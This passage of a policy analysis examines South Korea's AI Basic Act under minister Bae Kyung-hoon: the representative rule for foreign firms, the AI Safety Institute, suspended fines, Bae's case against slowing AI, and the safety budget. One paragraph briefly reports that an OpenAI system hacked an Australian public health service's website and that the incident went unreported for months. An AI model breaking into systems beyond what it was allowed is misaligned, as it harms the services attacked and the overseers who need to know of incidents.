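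Public funding would not exempt the project, and the exclusion for defence and security would apply only if the model had no other use. If Article 32 applied, the developer would send its safety reports to the minister who had proposed the project. Bae could make the safety duties a condition of the investment in advance, so that they applied regardless of how much computation the model used.

### A representative in Korea

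Foreign companies run most of the models likely to exceed the threshold, and the ministry needs someone in Korea to deal with. A foreign operator with no address or office there must appoint a representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about 660 million US dollars) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about 6.6 million dollars) in the previous year
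- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a fine for failing to obey a suspension or corrective order from the ministry

The ministry clarified the last condition in the final decree, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. The condition applies to small firms that have already ignored the ministry once, and it will apply to hardly any firms while the ministry is not imposing fines.

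The second condition is the easiest to meet. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* mentions a requirement that the revenue come from Korea. If there is none, an American company with $7 million in AI revenue and a few Korean customers would need a representative.

The representative submits the safety results for high-performance AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures required for high-impact AI. Cooley adds that the representative is legally responsible for responding to government inquiries. The listed tasks do not include labelling, although the International Trade Administration expects transparency to be the most immediate issue for foreign companies.

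The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is only 0.003% of the revenue in the first condition. No specific foreign firm is known to have appointed one under the Act, and Bae is not known to have commented on the rule. Companies with an office in Korea don't need a representative, so even a complete list of firms that have appointed one would omit some large firms.

ITIF objects that revenue and user numbers are poor indicators of risk. It wants closer oversight only of high-impact systems, whether the operator is Korean or foreign. This objection is persuasive against the AI revenue condition, which can catch a small company with a harmless product, but it is weaker against the whole rule. Officials can visit a Korean operator but may have no address for a foreign one, and the rule makes up for that practical difference. ITIF's alternative would also rely on foreign firms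 to classify their own systems as high-impact before the ministry had anyone to ask about them.

### The AI Safety Institute

Article 12 gives the AI Safety Institute its legal basis (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). According to DLA Piper, the minister is responsible for running it. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. It analyses AI risks, develops standards and techniques for evaluating safety, and works with other countries.

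One of its publications, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서* by 최, 송, 주 and colleagues, is a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Korean developers may need it sooner than the ministry's own safety guideline, because a company that trained the trillion-parameter model in the example and sold it in Europe would be well over the EU's threshold but still under Korea's.

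In October 2026 a reporter visited the institute and described it as building the national system for evaluating AI safety (정, 2026, *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*). The reporter also visited Selectstar, one of the private companies that do similar work. It evaluates AI services that businesses already use and deliberately attacks them to find weaknesses.

The institute can supply the methods for judging a safety report, but operators submit the reports to the minister, and only the minister can order changes. ITIF wants the institute to test AI systems after release and says this would require amending Article 12. The testing would also require staff and money, but no figure for the institute's staff or budget was found. The government has set aside only 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust as a whole in 2027, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월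 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

Bae does not appear to have said publicly what part the institute should play in applying Article 32. The question will be harder to avoid if the frontier project goes ahead, because the institute would then be evaluating a model that its own minister had proposed. Publishing the institute's findings, as ITIF suggests, would be especially useful in that case, because outsiders could check whether it had tested the Korean model as rigorously as the foreign ones.

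## Suspended fines and the argument against slowing down

Companies that neglect their duties under the AI Basic Act are not currently fined. Bae supported suspending the fines before he took office, and the ministry did so under him. In September 2026 he argued publicly that Korea cannot risk slowing AI down and promised "brakes" that work, for which the Act is the most obvious candidate.

### From the hearing to the guidance period

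At his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, Bae backed revising the Act to suspend the provision on fines, as Yoo reported. On 8 September, the ministry proposed suspending fines without revising the Act. Its draft rules included a guidance period in which officials would respond to violations with corrective orders and advice instead of immediate fines. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the ministry had not yet decided how long the period would last. An official told the newspaper that a task force with more than 80 private experts had worked on the rules and that the ministry would introduce "only the minimum necessary regulations".

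Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, attacked the plan that month in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min wrote that the ministry had described the aim in its own documents as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". If so, Bae got in substance what he had supported at the hearing. Min also called the grace period "multi-year", which was premature, since the ministry later settled on at least one year.

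The ministry can end the guidance period on its own after the first year, whereas a suspension written into the Act would have lasted until the Assembly lifted it. The guidance period is therefore the better instrument, provided the ministry is willing to end it.

Companies had a good case for some relief. They had little time to prepare, and it would be unfair to fine a company for misreading a rule that the ministry is still rewriting.

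But some of the Act's fines enforce duties that need little interpretation. A chatbot operator can easily understand that it must tell users they are talking to AI. A company that has received a corrective order can't claim to be confused, because the ministry has told it what to change. The ministry could have suspended fines for first violations and kept the fine for ignoring an order.

### What the ministry can still do

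The duties apply during the guidance period, and the minister keeps the legal power to investigate companies and order corrections. How often he will use it against startups is less certain, because in October 2025 he gave a sympathetic answer in parliament about the pressure investigations put on them.

The grace period also weakens the ministry's orders. The Act's penalty for ignoring an order is a fine, and Min describes the grace period as covering all administrative fines. If so, a company that refuses to comply would risk bad publicity and the ministry's displeasure, but not a fine.

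The suspension of fines can end in January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry is not known to have announced an extension beyond that month or a date for the first fines. It doesn't strictly need to announce an extension, because "at least a year" sets no end date. Publishing a date would have little downside for the ministry and would give companies a reason to finish preparing.

### The post of 16 September

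On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then agreed that developers should moderate their pace. Bae responded four days later in a social media post titled "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility".

He granted that there were problems to take seriously, 안 reported, naming the leading companies' investment race, the use of data, the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI and the dispute over distillation (training one model on another's output). "We cannot afford to slow down AI now," he wrote. He argued that Korea had to go beyond language models to models that understand images and models that act on what they see, as robots must.

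His argument has four steps:

1. Countries with frontier AI will gain an advantage in their economies and security, as well as in technology.
2. Slowing down is therefore "an entirely different matter" for a country that is catching up than for one already ahead.
3. Speed brings competitiveness and safety brings sustainability, so a country needs both.
4. Korea should accelerate research and industrial use, and equip itself with brakes that work when there is danger.

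박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, read the post as the official position of the person in charge of AI policy. That seems right, because Bae also used the post to list the government's projects and promise to deliver them.

### Who loses by slowing down

The first step is plausible, and Bae had made much the same point in July when he warned of dependence on foreign AI. The second depends on who slows down. Suppose the leading developers are 12 months ahead of Korea and everyone improves at the same pace:

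- If Korea alone halves its pace, it loses another six months' worth of progress every year. After two years the gap has doubled to 24 months.
- If the leaders alone halve their pace, Korea catches up in two years.
- If everyone halves their pace, the gap stays at 12 months' worth of progress.

Bae's argument is convincing in the first case. But Amodei's proposal concerned frontier AI, which Korea doesn't yet have. On 25 November, Bae said he expected Korea's independent foundation model to roughly match current Chinese models (연, 2026, *배경훈 "AI 자율 행동 확산...종합 대응 마련할 것"*). A slowdown among the leaders would help a country in that position, so Bae could have welcomed one abroad without accepting one in Korea.

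The example is crude. Korea has more reason to hurry if AI speeds up AI research, because the leaders' advantage may then grow by itself, and less reason if followers can easily copy what the leaders have discovered. Any common limit is also risky for Korea, because a fixed ceiling on AI ability could stop newcomers just as they catch up.

Korea's lag in AI affects only how much it gains from moving quickly. A hospital's faulty diagnostic system harms patients just as much whether its developer ranks first or tenth in the world. Bae's second step is therefore a reason to value speed more, but not to accept weaker safeguards, and he did not claim that it was.

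### Speed and safety together

Bae is right that speed and safety can support each other. A company whose product injures people will lose customers, and some safety work needs to be done quickly. Delaying the planned AI model specialised in security, for example, would not make anyone safer. In October Bae promised to bring that model forward from its original date of July 2027, because a frontier model would take longer.

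He developed the idea at the ministry's strategy meeting on 25 November. He said national competitiveness would depend on both how intelligent AI is and how safely a country turns AI's independent decisions and actions into economic value. This is a stronger claim than the one in his post because it treats safety as part of the product.

At the same meeting, however, he said it was important to become competitive in every field of AI and to build up visible examples of its use. He would develop a comprehensive response to social effects and threats "on this basis". He expected AI to spread across industry within two to three years, or one to two at the earliest. It may be unfair to read a timetable into a spoken remark, but a response developed after AI has spread is different from having safeguards in place from the start.

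Another speaker at the meeting, Hanyang University law professor Yoon Hye-sun, proposed licensing AI researchers and developers and introducing AI liability insurance. Insurance would suit Bae's argument because insurers that have to pay for accidents would charge careless companies more, while careful ones could move as fast as they liked. But insurers would first need to know who is liable, and the government has not settled that even for its own "AI for All" service.

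### Whether the Act is a working brake

Safety rules have to work even when companies would rather not slow down. The Act mostly relies on companies to classify their own systems, assess their own risks and report the results, and the minister isn't using fines to enforce his orders during the guidance period.

On 23 September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI system had hacked the website of an Australian public health service, and that the company had not told the Australian government for months (김, 2026, *빌 게이츠 "AI, 악의적 세력이 쓰면 10억명 죽을 수도" 경고*). Under the Korean ministry's draft notice of September 2025, the operator of a high-performance model would have to report a serious incident within seven days. If an operator in Korea stayed silent for months, the minister could order it to report once he found out, but for now it could ignore the order without being fined.

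Most companies probably wouldn't, since they want to stay on good terms with the ministry. The duties also require companies to appoint people and write plans, some of which will prevent accidents even without enforcement. These benefits are worth having, but the duties work best on companies already inclined to be careful.

Min thinks effective oversight will have to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has its own enforcement agency. That law may well stop a company from misusing applicants' data. It is much less useful against a model that helps someone break into a power company, or a chatbot that gives a pensioner wrong advice without storing any data.

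So without fines, the Act can slow AI development only slightly, if at all. Bae could strengthen it without slowing research by restoring the fine for ignoring corrective orders. A company would have to pay only after the ministry had found a violation, explained it and asked for a correction.

### Gates and Amodei

Lawmakers soon asked Bae about the warnings from abroad. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had told NBC on 25 September that AI was powerful enough to trigger an event that would kill a billion people. He worried most about malicious people combining the latest AI tools. He wanted the US Congress to pass safeguards and oversight, and said nobody thought self-regulation was enough.

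On 28 September, in the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee, Bae responded that the government was also working on safety and trust, according to 이데일리's *빌 게이츠 'AI 경고' 발언에…배경훈 "정부도 안전·신뢰 노력"* (2026). Korea does have a law, which Gates could not say of the United States. Gates had also said that legislation might burden the industry somewhat without slowing AI development much. If he is right, Bae's third step is correct, and the case for suspending fines to protect Korea's speed is weaker.

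Bae was sharper about Amodei. At the ministry's audit on 6 October, he called Amodei's warnings about AI "self-contradictory" (이율배반적) in reply to a question from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party, 이 (2026) reports in *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. He presumably meant that Amodei warns of the danger while his company builds the most advanced models.

That common complaint has some merit, because a leading company has an interest in rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But a company can also build fast while asking for a common slowdown without contradicting itself, if it believes that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the lead. Bae uses the same reasoning when he says that Korea can't slow down by itself, so if that reasoning excuses Korea, it also partly excuses Anthropic.

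The warning could be true even if it were hypocritical. Jeong Woo-joo, the head of the Korean AI company Indie J, argued in September that people should test whether a warning is valid separately from whether the proposed regulation would work, and should ask what entitles anyone to slow AI development (유, 2026, *AI 브레이크, 누가 밟을 수 있나?*). Korea could accept Amodei's account of the risks and still refuse to let American companies design the remedy.

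### The safety budget

Lee Ju-hee, also of the governing Democratic Party, turned Bae's driving metaphor against the government at the same audit. She asked whether it was pressing only the accelerator. Her figures came from the ministry and covered the government's proposal for its 2027 AI budget of 9.43 trillion won, as 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported. The safety category includes evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), work against deepfakes and impact assessment. The growth rates that 박 gives also allow an estimate for 2026:

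| | 2026 (estimate) | 2027 (proposal) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance and infrastructure | 2.85 trillion won | 6.149 trillion won | 116% |
| AI safety and trust | 20 billion won | 27.4 billion won | 36% |
| Ratio | about 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 | |

In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. Safety spending has grown, but spending on performance has grown much faster.

The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat. One project to buy servers with graphics processors costs 3.85 trillion won, about 140 times the whole safety budget, because the chips are expensive. Evaluators mostly need skilled people and some computing time. Nobody should expect a country to spend as much on testing AI as on building it, and no particular ratio is obviously right. A more useful question is which safety work the government has left unfunded.

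Lee Ju-hee gave the example of the Korea Internet & Security Agency's new centre for managing security vulnerabilities. The ministry had requested money to run it in 2027, but the government left the request out of its proposal. Yet officials had classified about 1,200 companies, in fields such as finance, health care and energy, as ones where a breach would do widespread damage. Lee Ju-hee argued that these companies' own checks were not enough to stop attacks at the level of frontier AI, and wanted the government to use advanced AI to check more of them continuously.

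Bae replied that the government had given the vulnerability checks lower priority for budgetary reasons. He said he would try to secure the money if the Assembly also took an interest. 안 and 서 (2026) reported the exchange in *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼" 지적에 배경훈 부총리 "확보 노력"*. Bae's ministry had asked for the money. But his post had said that Korea need not choose between speed and safety, and the government made that choice when it set its budget priorities.

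On 23 October Bae said that defending against AI-assisted hacking required a frontier model as well as the specialised security model, according to 이 (2026), in *배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*. Defenders do need AI about as good as the attackers', but they also need people to look for weaknesses in the meantime, and an existing centre can start that work before a new model is ready.

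The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and kept the total for AI at 9.4 trillion won (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Lawmakers can move funds within an unchanged total, so it is unclear whether the 27.4 billion won for safety changed or whether the vulnerability centre got its money. Even if they had doubled the safety budget by taking money from performance, the ratio of performance to safety spending would still be about 112 to 1.

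### The plan promised for December

After Lee Ju-hee's criticism, the ministry promised to announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리. As of 5 December, the ministry is not known to have published the plan.

Kim Myung-joo, the head of the AI Safety Institute, said in an interview on 19 November that a state which decides to become an AI society must give people somewhere to take the new worries this brings. He also warned that AI can harm people who don't use it (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). The victim of a deepfake is one example. The ministry's support desk for the Act answers companies' questions, and a similar desk for the public would be cheap.

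### Amending the Act

The ministry began reconsidering the Act about two months after it took effect. In late March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people, divided into sections for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a smaller drafting group started in September to turn the study group's discussions into articles of law. The drafting group includes heads of the study group's sections and experts who review the text clause by clause. It is also looking at AI agents, AI in robots and other machines, and the bills already before the Assembly.

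Where members disagree sharply, the group may write two or more versions of an article, which is a sensible way to keep civil society's proposals from being lost in a compromise. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026, after consulting other agencies.

In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, asked for 19 changes to the Act. One of its objections was that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*). Exempting a tool that summarises meetings would do no harm, but an exemption for all internal AI would also cover software that ranks job applicants or monitors workers, which affects those people even though customers don't see it.

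On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and said that rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. It made an exception for misuse of AI that creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights. If existing laws can't deal with such a danger, the government is to legislate quickly, according to 김. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was a law that companies could predict and that let the public feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

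Clearer standards would help both groups. But the committee's approach makes the government itself unlikely to propose duties for the employers and banks that use high-impact AI, because those duties would be new. Rejected applicants would have to show that the danger was already real, which is difficult for people who may not know that AI assessed them.

At the committee's meeting, Bae spoke about coordinating the ministries' AI policies with large public and private investments, and about quickly obtaining world-class AI. He is not known to have said what the drafting group should change. The only amendment he has clearly supported is the suspension of fines.
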